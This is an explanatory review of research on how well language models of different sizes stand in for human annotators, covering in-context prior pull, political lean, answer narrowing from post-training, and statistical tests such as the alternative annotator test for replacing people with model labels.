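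This is weak evidence about size because it includes only one pair of models from the same family, the size of GPT-3.5 is unknown, and the team did not control for post-training. More importantly, the two Llama 2 models scored about equally well on the tweets, so the stronger pull did not make the larger model a worse annotator there.

The measure also makes a model that answers more consistently seem to have a stronger pull. Suppose two models both ignore the labels in the examples. On yes-or-no questions, one gives its default answer 95 percent of the time. The other gives it 70 percent of the time, because its answer changes with the wording of the prompt. The default answer is correct on 65 percent of items.

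| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two of its own runs | 0.905 | 0.58 |
| Agreement with the true labels | 0.635 | 0.56 |
| Prior pull | 0.27 | 0.02 |

Neither model learns from the examples, but the one with steadier default answers has a much larger pull. Chochlakis and colleagues found that default answers varied less between runs as models got larger, so steadiness may explain part of their result. They found no sign that default answers were steadier than answers given after correct examples, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

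Written reasoning did not remove the pull. A follow-up paper, *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues, 2024), added experts' reasoning to the examples and tested six models on 100 GoEmotions comments and 100 Reddit comments labelled for moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. On emotions, the reasoning helped the smallest model a great deal and the best ones very little. When the team attached the reasoning to the wrong examples, the larger models' answers hardly changed, and were still closer to the answers given after correct reasoning than to the true labels.

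However, the larger and more capable models also scored better on emotions in this follow-up, and their default readings were often sensible. The team judged Llama 3 70B's reasoning relevant and plausible for 90 percent of the emotion comments, and found that its labels followed from the reasoning 98 percent of the time. Some of the mismatch with the dataset may therefore be ordinary disagreement about what a comment expresses.

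### Labels that combine several annotators

The labels in the prompt may be part of the reason. Majority labels combine several people's judgements, so they may not follow a consistent rule. For example, two annotators who treat every insult as anger may outvote a third on one post, while two who don't may form the majority on the next. A model shown both posts can learn little from them.

Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* by showing models the same examples with either the combined labels or one annotator's labels. They used six models and 11 annotators from the same two Reddit datasets. With 45 examples in the prompt, models usually matched the combined labels worse than they matched individual annotators, and the combined labels ranked at the 22nd percentile on average. Models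 also tended to match an annotator better when that annotator agreed less with the majority, although only 6 of the 17 correlations in that direction were significant. This fits the result from the Learning with Disagreements competition, where an annotator's own earlier labels improved predictions.

The evidence is correlational, and each group of annotators had only 71 to 100 test posts. Inconsistent labels also can't be the whole explanation, because a small BERT-based model trained on the combined labels did far better than the language models. Those labels must therefore contain a pattern that a model can learn.

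One annotator's labels allow a rough test of whether size matters. This annotator used the label "authority" whenever a post mentioned even one authority figure, a clear habit that a model could learn from examples. The team measured how much a model's F1 for this annotator rose when the examples had the annotator's real labels instead of random ones, and did the same for "equality", a label chosen at random for comparison.

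| Models and prompt | Authority, smaller | Authority, larger | Equality, smaller | Equality, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 70B, labels only | +0.082 | +0.018 | −0.071 | +0.053 |
| Llama 2, with reasoning | +0.173 | +0.150 | −0.327 | +0.206 |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B, labels only | +0.161 | +0.084 | +0.035 | +0.140 |
| Llama 3, with reasoning | +0.195 | +0.141 | +0.181 | +0.138 |

The smaller model gained more on authority in all four comparisons, as would happen if larger models were pulled more strongly toward their priors. But the larger model gained more on equality in three of the four. Scores often varied by 0.1 or more between runs, so neither pattern is reliable.

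### Larger models follow swapped labels more readily

A different kind of experiment seems to contradict the idea that larger models ignore examples. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels in the examples, marking every positive film review negative and every negative one positive. A model that follows the examples should also swap the labels on new reviews, so its accuracy against the true labels should fall below 50 percent.

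With swapped labels, small models' accuracy stayed near or above 50 percent on average across six tasks, including hate speech. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 percent with correct labels to 22.5 percent with swapped ones. In the PaLM family, accuracy fell as low as 31 percent for base models but stayed at or above chance for versions trained to follow instructions. That training seems to have strengthened the models' default reading.

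The team also replaced the labels with meaningless words, "foo" and "bar", so that a model could succeed only by learning from the examples. On hate speech, PaLM's accuracy jumped between 8 and 62 billion parameters. However, the division into small and large models is partly circular, because the team counts GPT-3's largest model, which has about 175 billion parameters, as small on the grounds that it did not follow swapped labels.

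A newer experiment shows how both findings could be true. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested Qwen3 base models of four sizes on simple distinctions, such as whether a sentence is about animals or food. Each prompt had 12 examples, with either the natural labels ("animal" and "food") or the same two words swapped. To get the score, or margin, they divided the probability of the label the examples call for by that of the other label and took the natural logarithm. A margin of 2 means the examples' label is about seven times as probable as the other.

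The average of the margins for natural and swapped labels is the part of the margin that comes from following the examples, and half the difference between them is the part that comes from what the words mean.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, natural labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin, swapped labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Part from the examples | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
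| Part from word meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |

Larger models had a stronger default reading, but the effect of the examples grew even faster with size, so larger models were also better at overriding that default. The comparison is cleaner than most because all four models come from one family, but the distinctions have clear right answers and the largest model has only 8 billion parameters.

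Emotion labels may give different results from swapped labels because they are harder to learn from examples. Swapping two labels is a single rule, and every example fits it. Learning how a group of annotators separates anger from sadness takes many examples, some of which will conflict. If a model learns little from the examples, its default reading will dominate, even if it is good at following clear examples. This is a plausible way to reconcile the results, but none of these studies tested it.

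The content of the prompt also matters in tests of factual recall, where larger models were less affected by false claims but more affected by irrelevant words. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, put text before a question and measured how much it raised the model's score for a wrong answer. A false statement, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", raised it by 9.69 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model (111 million parameters) and by 2.30 in the largest (13 billion). An irrelevant word, such as "Calculator", raised the score for that same word by 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest. The Pythia models showed the same trends.

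Results for small models are inconsistent. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with little more than a billion parameters learned swapped labels from examples, on tasks that included hate speech. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models gave the swapped label on about 52 percent of film reviews, which is close to guessing. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this number is meaningless because it counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which is impossible with two labels.

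*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proposes a theoretical explanation for why larger models tend to be more sensitive to noise in the prompt. If combined labels act as noise, larger models might do worse because the examples mislead them, whereas prior pull implies that they do worse because they disregard the examples.

Neither account explains DeepSeek's results on negative emotions. Its models predicted disagreement poorly even when Ni and colleagues gave them no solved examples, so they had none to disregard or be misled by. The models' default reading of the text may have been further from the annotators' reading, but that would also need explaining.

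### Firmer political positions

If larger models express stronger political views, they might label political posts less like a mixed group of annotators would. The study most directly about size is by Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*. They gave seven open models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, an online guide that compares German voters' opinions with the parties' positions. The models answered yes, neutral or no, coded as 0, 1 and 2. A model's alignment with a party is

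alignment = (1/N) Σ (1 − |A − B| / 2)

where A is the party's answer to a statement, B is the model's and N is the number of statements. The same answer scores 1, opposite answers score 0, and a neutral answer scores 0.5 against a yes or a no.

To get a single number, the team imagined a parliament in which each party's share of the seats is proportional to the model's alignment with it. They spaced the five parties evenly from left to right, with the Left at −1, the Social Democrats at −0.5, the Greens at 0, the Christian Democrats at 0.5 and the AfD at 1. The lean is the average position of the seats. For example, if a model's alignments with the five parties were 0.70, 0.65, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.40, its lean would be −0.375/2.90, or 13 percent to the left.

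Every model leaned left, by an average of 9 percent for the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14 percent for the two with 32 billion and 22 percent for the two with 70 billion. Ranking the models by lean also put them in order of size. If size had no effect and the models were independent, the chance of this ordering would be 1 in 210.

But the models are not independent. The two largest are Llama models from Meta, and the two medium-sized ones are reasoning models. Only Llama 2 and Llama 3 allow comparisons within a family, though the larger model was further left in both.

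The score depends heavily on the parties' assumed positions. The paper describes the Greens as centre-left but places them in the middle. Moving them to −0.5 would raise the lean in the example from 13 to 24 percent. The paper may also contain a calculation error. It puts the real parliament at 37 percent to the right, but the formula gives 21 percent for the seats these parties won in 2025 (64, 120, 85, 208 and 152, from left to right).

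A model can also appear to move left just by giving fewer neutral answers. Suppose no party gave a neutral answer, and the model in the example switched a random half of its answers to neutral. All its alignments would move halfway towards 0.5, and its lean would fall from 13 to 7 percent, even though its other answers stayed the same. Neutral answers were common in some tests. One of the 32-billion-parameter models gave 21 in German and none in English. The trend with size could therefore come from fewer neutral answers, more left-wing answers, or both.

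Studies that test more models find less evidence of a link with size. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, asked 43 models questions from US surveys. Most leaned left or centre-left, but size did not strongly predict their political behaviour.

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 89 political statements, with 30 versions of each prompt. Size made little difference among the open models trained to follow instructions. Llama with 13 billion parameters was close to the 7-billion version, and Falcon with 40 billion was close to its 7-billion version. Post-training had a much clearer effect. The base models were near the centre on average, while their instruction-tuned versions were further left and usually less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Both larger and smaller chat models have had such training, so it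 can shift answers left without producing a trend with size.

*Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024), which also used statements from voting guides, found that large models agreed with centre parties more often than medium-sized models did, but agreed with right-leaning parties equally often. It also noted that left-leaning and centre parties agreed with more of the statements than right-leaning parties did, so a program that always answers "agree" would appear to lean left.

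*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) does find a trend with size. Reward models, which RLHF uses to predict people's preferences, favored left-leaning statements over right-leaning ones more strongly as model size increased. The paper calls this inverse scaling. Ethan Perez and colleagues had earlier found, similarly, that RLHF pushed larger models further towards liberal answers.

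Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, separate how firmly a model holds a position from which side it favours. They asked nine models for their position on 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries, using seven different prompts. When measuring which side a model favoured, they left out any post that the model supported in some answers and opposed in others. The lean score from Exler and colleagues mixes firmness with direction.

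Even a clear trend in political lean would not show that larger models label posts less well. These studies all measure the positions that a model states or favours, but a model could state left-wing positions and still correctly predict that a conservative annotator would find a post harmless. Few researchers have checked whether political lean and labelling are connected. In an overview of 13 earlier studies of political bias, Faulborn and colleagues list only one that also tested how models label hate speech.

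### Answers that narrow to one option

The third explanation is that larger models spread their answers less, so they miss the minority of annotators. Post-training is the most likely source of this narrowing. In the standard mathematical description of RLHF, training changes the probability of an answer y as follows:

p_after(y) ∝ p_before(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here r is the predicted human rating, and β sets how strongly training discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. Suppose a base model gives "hateful" a 60 percent chance, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If r/β is higher by 2 for "hateful" than for "not hateful", training multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, and the chance rises to 92 percent. So a modest preference in the ratings can turn a divided answer into a nearly unanimous one. If the ratings favoured neither answer, the split would stay at 60 to 40, so post-training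 doesn't have to narrow every answer.

A narrower model can improve on majority labels while getting worse on divided items. Suppose people split 95 to 5 on some posts and 60 to 40 on others. Model A gives the majority label an 80 percent chance on every post, and model B gives it 98 percent.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one sampled label matches the majority | 80% | 98% |
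| Gap from people's split, agreed posts | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Gap from people's split, divided posts | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Model B also has the smaller average gap when fewer than 40 percent of the posts are divided. On an ordinary test set, model B would therefore score better on both measures, and those scores would hide its large errors on the divided posts.

Post-trained models give narrow answers, as text-davinci-003 and the models in *Speak vs. Know* did on surveys. SimBench fits this pattern, since instruction tuning made models match people less well on the questions that divided people most.

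Gao and Gao directly compare the effects of post-training and size. Among their base models, the average margin with natural labels corresponds to odds of about 9 to 1 at 0.6 billion parameters, 220 to 1 at 4 billion and 850 to 1 at 8 billion. Post-training the 4-billion-parameter model raised its odds to over a million to one. This multiplied the margin by about 2.6, whereas doubling the model's size multiplied it by 1.25.

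In this experiment the extra confidence was mostly justified, because the questions had right answers. If post-training also multiplied margins by 2.5 on disputed posts, a base model's 60 percent would become 73 percent and its 80 percent would become 97 percent. But Gao and Gao tested a post-trained model at only one size, so their results can't show whether the effect of post-training grows with model size.

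The annotation study by Ni and colleagues suggests that larger models don't narrow their answers more, at least for stated percentages. If narrowing increased with size, errors on the most disputed items should increase too, but they were about as large at 671 billion parameters as at 8 billion, and models of every size were too confident. The evidence so far better fits narrowing that accompanies post-training at all sizes than narrowing that grows with size. Post-training on problems with one correct answer might narrow answers further, but the comparison of RLVR and RLHF models was too uneven to show this.

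### An experiment to separate the explanations

The three explanations predict different kinds of error, so one experiment could distinguish them. It would use several sizes from one model family, with a base version and a post-trained version of each, and posts that many people have labelled. Each model would state or assign a probability p̂ that an annotator says yes. The researchers would then fit this equation to the individual annotators' labels, separately for each model:

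logit(p) = a + b × logit(p̂)

Here p is the actual chance that an annotator says yes, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A model whose percentages are right on average has a = 0 and b = 1.

If narrowing is responsible, b should fall as models get larger, and fall more in the post-trained versions. For example, if people split 60 to 40 whenever a model predicts 90 percent, and 40 to 60 whenever it predicts 10 percent, b is only 0.18. Simple rescaling would correct this kind of error, so narrowing would be the likely cause if larger models no longer did worse afterward.

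Political positions should instead affect a. The test would use pairs of posts that are identical except for their target, such as a left-wing or a right-wing politician. Annotators would have to label both versions, because people may also react differently to them. If a model overestimates offence at attacks on one side and underestimates it for the other, a will differ between the two sets of posts. If political positions explain the effect of model size, that difference should grow with size. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) already measures political bias through sentiment labels, using two sizes each of Qwen and Llama 3, so its method could be adapted.

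To test prior pull, researchers could have each model label the posts with no examples, with examples from one consistent annotator, and with the same examples but shuffled labels. If prior pull is the cause, replacing the shuffled labels with the real ones should improve a larger model less than a smaller one. If larger models are instead more sensitive to noise, the shuffled labels should harm them more than they harm small models. Repeating every condition several times would show how much of the difference comes from larger models giving steadier answers.

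The three Tulu models suggested earlier for a first test of size would also suit this experiment, as would the Llama 3.1 base models they come from. If larger models did worse without showing any of these patterns, the next thing to examine would be differences in training data.

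## How should a model be chosen to stand in for human judges?

The choice depends first on what the labels are for, because different uses require different tests of the model. A website that must either remove a post or leave it up needs one label for each post, while a company that wants to know how many users would object needs the spread of views.

| | One label per item | Spread of views |
|---|---|---|
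| Human labels per pilot item | At least 3 | 20 or more if possible |
| Output to request from the model | A label | A percentage for each label |
| Measures | F1 or kappa | Average gap and VarCorr |
| Constant-answer baseline | The most common label | The average share, or 50 percent on divided items |
| Established test for replacing a person | Yes | No |

### The pilot sample

The pilot should be a random sample of the texts the model will later label. For a single label, three annotators and 50 to 100 items are often enough, according to *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025).

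Measuring the spread of judgments takes more annotators, because a few votes poorly estimate how the whole population would split. Suppose 60 percent of the population would call a post hateful, and a model predicts exactly 60 percent. If only five people label the post, their share will differ from the model's prediction by 17 points on average. The average difference falls to about 9 points with 20 people and to between 5 and 6 with 50. With five annotators, an average gap of 17 points can therefore be the best any model could do.

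Researchers should compare at least two sizes from one model family, using the same items and prompts. In a pilot, a small difference between them may be due to chance. If two sizes give different yes-or-no labels on 40 of 200 items, the larger one must match the majority of human judges on at least 27 of those 40 for its advantage to be significant at the 5 percent level. If neither size is clearly better, researchers can choose the smaller one, which is usually cheaper to run.

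Reiter and colleagues found that the layout of the task can matter as much as the model, so the pilot should include several prompts. Researchers can pick the best prompt on half of the items and score it on the other half, because part of its lead on the first half will be luck.

Every model should also have to outperform a baseline that gives the same answer for every item. Where a few thousand human-labelled items already exist, a small fine-tuned encoder is a useful second baseline. In the study by Ni and colleagues, encoders predicted disagreement better than prompted models on four of five datasets.

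Scores on items that divide annotators should go in a separate row, but the votes that identify those items shouldn't also be used to score the model. If 80 percent of people would say yes to an item, five annotators will split three to two about a quarter of the time. Many items that look divided are therefore fairly clear. With enough annotators, researchers can use half of them to sort the items and the other half to score the model.

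### The alternative annotator test

An F1 of 0.7 doesn't show whether a model can replace a person, because individual people also disagree with the majority label. The alternative annotator test compares the model with each annotator directly:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the model and the share who agree with the person left out.
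2. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both. Dividing by the number of items gives ρ(model) and ρ(person).
3. Test whether ρ(model) is greater than ρ(person) − ε. The allowance ε reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when the annotators are crowd-workers, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.2 when they are experts.
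4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

The test statistic in the third step is

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

where d̄ is ρ(person) − ρ(model), s is the standard deviation of the difference across items, and n is the number of items.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla label 100 posts as hateful or not. They all agree on 60. Ana disagrees with the other two on 8 posts, Ben on 12 and Carla on 20. The model's label differs from all three of theirs on 10 of the 60 posts they agree on. On the divided posts, the model's label matches the majority on 5 of the 8 where Ana disagrees, 8 of the 12 where Ben does and 16 of the 20 where Carla does.

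| Person left out | Model closer to the other two | Person closer | Ties | ρ(model) | ρ(person) | p-value, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 10 | 85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Ben | 8 | 10 | 82 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Carla | 16 | 10 | 74 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.001 |

With three tests, the correction requires the smallest p-value to be below about 0.009 and the next below 0.018. The model therefore beats only Carla, one of the three annotators, and fails. But if the researcher describes the annotators as skilled and sets ε to 0.15, the model beats all three. The researcher should therefore choose ε before anyone sees the results.

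The person is closer on exactly 10 posts in every row because, with three annotators and yes-or-no labels, a person can be closer than the model only on posts where all three people agree. On a divided post, the model is closer than the odd one out if it matches the majority, and all other comparisons are ties.

A skewed dataset can also let a useless model pass. In one set of summary ratings, the majority score was 5 out of 5 for 89 percent of items, and Calderon and colleagues note that a model that always answered 5 would pass. They address this by giving more weight to items with rarer majority labels.

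### Testing without shared annotators

The test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which is uncommon in crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. For each item, it draws three human labels at random, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much agreement changes across the dataset. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items.

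The test measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Disagreement is 1 minus alpha, and by default the model may increase it by at most a tenth. If the human alpha is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60 and may rise to 0.66, so alpha with the model included may fall to 0.34. The model passes if it stays within its limit in at least 95 percent of the resamples.

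This allowance grows as people agree less. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when the human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. On a set of images with known right answers, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

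The team tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a chain-of-thought prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 cases. No model passed on the severity of hate speech or on persuasiveness, but every model passed on predicting the star ratings of restaurant reviews.

On 10 of the 11 text datasets in the main results, replacing a human label with one from Gemma 3 12B gave higher agreement than using one from Gemma 3 4B. Qwen3 14B beat Qwen3 8B on only 6, and on ratings of prompt quality, agreement fell from 0.39 with the smaller model to 0.15 with the larger one. The team didn't test these differences for significance, but they are a good reason to compare sizes again for each new task.

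### When annotators hold different views

Both tests favour a model that sides with the largest group. Suppose seven annotators share one view of what counts as hateful and three share another. On posts where the groups differ, a model that always sides with the seven ties with each of them. It beats each of the three because most of the remaining annotators agree with it. A model that always sides with the three loses to each of the seven and fails. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model under their test for categories always predicts the majority vote.

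Omar and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group was dominant, even if it made fewer random errors than the people did.

One solution is to run the test separately within each group. Omar and colleagues did this with 300 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. They divided the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when all raters were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in three groups.

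These failures were narrow, and a model given 13 tests has many chances to fail one by bad luck. Agreement among all the raters was only 0.20, the lowest level at which the team recommends using the test. The results don't prove that the three models misjudge Latinx raters' views, but they show that passing the test on the whole pool doesn't rule that out.

Under a second variant of the test, a model also fails if it makes the labels agree too much. This matters to anyone studying disagreement, because 49 of the 71 passes came from models that raised agreement above the human level. But the variant needs far more data. In simulations, a model exactly as noisy as the human judges passed only 36 percent of the time with 200 items and 52 percent with 300.

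Even this variant uses a single label from the model for each item. Omar and colleagues leave testing the model's full distribution to future work. Until that is done, researchers who need the spread of views will have to rely on the average gap and VarCorr, comparing both with the results for a constant answer.

### How a judge's score depends on human agreement

A model judge matches people more often when those people agree with one another. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had five people rate each of about 30,000 conversational replies, most of them written by language models. They then compared a model judge's ratings with the human rating that got the most votes for each reply. The table shows the judge's agreement with that rating.

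| Votes for the winning rating | Annotators themselves | Model, five-point scale | Model, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.755 |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

No single rating has broad support among the replies at the top, so the low scores there don't necessarily mean that the judge is worse at difficult replies. On the five-point scale, the judge trails the annotators by only 0.13 on the most divided replies and by 0.37 on the unanimous ones. The second gap is somewhat inflated, because the annotators score 1.00 on unanimous replies by definition, and a sixth person wouldn't always agree with the other five. Even so, the judge often differed from a rating that all five people gave.

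An overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of items. On the five-point scale, this judge would score 0.63 on a pilot of replies on which human judges were unanimous, and about 0.49 if they were unanimous on half the replies and badly divided on the other half. Scores from different datasets aren't comparable unless they are broken down by human agreement.

### Newer models need a new test

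A newer model isn't automatically closer to human judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) had models choose between two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' choices 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for people. Sarah Wang (November 2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two newer models scored near chance and a third newer model scored below chance.

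With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the best model's score is clearly below the human estimate but barely distinguishable from guessing. A drop from 60 to 50 percent between two models could easily be chance, so the rerun doesn't show that models have become worse at this task, though it gives no sign that they have improved. It also can't show whether size matters, because the developers haven't published the newer models' parameter counts.

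Omar and colleagues found something similar on a wider range of tasks. With the best prompt for each dataset, GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17 datasets and GPT-5.6 Luna on 9. Gemma 3 12B, an older open model, passed on 8. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, passing on 16 of 20. A team that replaces its model should therefore repeat the pilot, which takes little work if it has kept the human labels.

### Combining model labels with human labels

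A model that isn't good enough to replace people can still reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model gives 10,000 comments an average 30 percent probability of being hateful. People then label a random 300 of them and call 25 percent of those hateful, while the model's average for the same 300 is 32 percent. The model was 7 points too high on the sample, so subtracting 7 points from its overall average gives a corrected estimate of 23 percent for all the comments.

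Wang and Li used this kind of correction to estimate how the share of hate speech differs between platforms. They write the corrected value for each text as

corrected value = g + (S/π)(Y − g)

where g is the model's prediction, Y is the human label, and π is the chance of choosing the text for human labelling. S is 1 if people labelled the text and 0 otherwise. Random sampling removes the model's bias on average, but a poor model still adds noise.

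In the hate-speech data, the typical error in the platform differences was 5.23 percentage points with 300 human-labelled comments and no model. Using a model's probabilities directly in the formula increased the error to 5.78 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 5.62 with Qwen3-32B. Only Claude Sonnet 5 reduced it, to 4.84.

Wang and Li got better results with a second method. They used the human labels to train a simple model that predicts a text's human label from the language model's output, then put its predictions into the formula. The error fell to between 4.66 and 4.81 for all three models. If error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, this improvement is about as useful as having 55 to 80 more human-labelled comments.

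Keeping the full probabilities also gave better results than keeping only the most likely label, with either method and in all nine combinations of model and dataset. With the second method, it reduced the number of human labels needed on news sentences by 5.7 to 11.9 percent at the smaller budgets. On hate speech, with 150 labelled comments, the reduction was 5.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 1.5 percent for Qwen3-32B and about zero for Luna. None of these corrections can remove an error that is also in the human labels.

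### What a simulated respondent is worth

For survey answers, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, express a model's accuracy as the number of real people whose answers would give an equally good estimate:

r = V / G

V is the variance of one person's answer, summed over the options, and G is the model's squared error, summed the same way. Both are averages over many questions. If people split 60 to 40, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48. If a model is typically off by 11 points on each option, G is about 0.024, so the model is as accurate as a sample of V / G, or about 20, respondents.

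If a model's prediction is worth r respondents, combining it with the answers of n real people gives an estimate worth n + r respondents, as long as the prediction is given the weight of r people. For example, if 15 of 30 people say yes and a model worth 20 respondents predicts 70 percent, the combined estimate is (30 × 50 + 20 × 70) / 50, or 58 percent. The weight doesn't have to be exact, since any weight up to twice r gives a better estimate than ignoring the model.

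Bang and colleagues tested 16 models on 961 questions from older surveys and 250 from polls conducted after the models were trained. Each model was worth between 6 and 23 respondents on the older surveys and between 7 and 49 on the new polls. Larger and more expensive models generally did better, but on the older surveys the five open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, were each worth only 6 to 8 respondents.

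Simple baselines did surprisingly well there. Giving every option an equal share matched a sample of 4 respondents. Using another population's real answer to the same question matched a sample of 10, which was better than any of the open models.

These are averages, and half of the best model's squared error came from the tenth of questions where it did worst. A model worth 23 people on average is therefore not necessarily a safe substitute for 23 people on any given question. The numbers also come from surveys and can't be applied to annotation, though the same formula would work there if enough people labelled each pilot item.

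### Why a panel of models is not a panel of people

Using several models may not recover a range of views, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two models did so more often when both were accurate or when they shared a developer or architecture. A panel of the most accurate models may therefore be less diverse than a panel of weaker ones.

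That measure works for multiple-choice questions but not for yes-or-no labels, where two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. Bang and colleagues instead correlate the errors in models' predicted shares. If N equally good models have errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies the worth of one model by

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Sixteen models would be worth 16 times as much as one if their errors were independent, but only 1.31 times as much if their errors had a correlation of 0.75. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the figure above 1.33.

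On the older surveys, the 16 models combined with the best possible weights were worth 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone. They would have been worth 207 if their errors had been independent. Agreement between models also did not mean they were right. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time.

The same problem probably affects annotation, since large models judging counterspeech agreed with one another much more than with experts. Five models that all call a post hateful may share one reading of it, whereas five people chosen at random would bring partly independent views.

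Giving a model real survey results improved its predictions more than adding other models did. On 246 questions from weekly US polls, Claude Fable 5.2's predictions were as informative as the answers of 31 respondents. Adding 12 other models raised this number by 1.5, while including the real results of three other questions from the same survey in the prompt raised it by 7. When the model had to predict the answers of a particular group, such as older voters, giving it the overall result made its predictions as informative as the answers of 163 members of that group, up from 27.

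It is uncertain whether this would work for annotation. Ni and colleagues added five solved examples to their prompts, but these often didn't help, perhaps because how people split over one post is a poor guide to how they will split over another. The group result suggests a different design, in which a mixed panel labels each post and the model predicts only how a particular group would differ from the whole panel.
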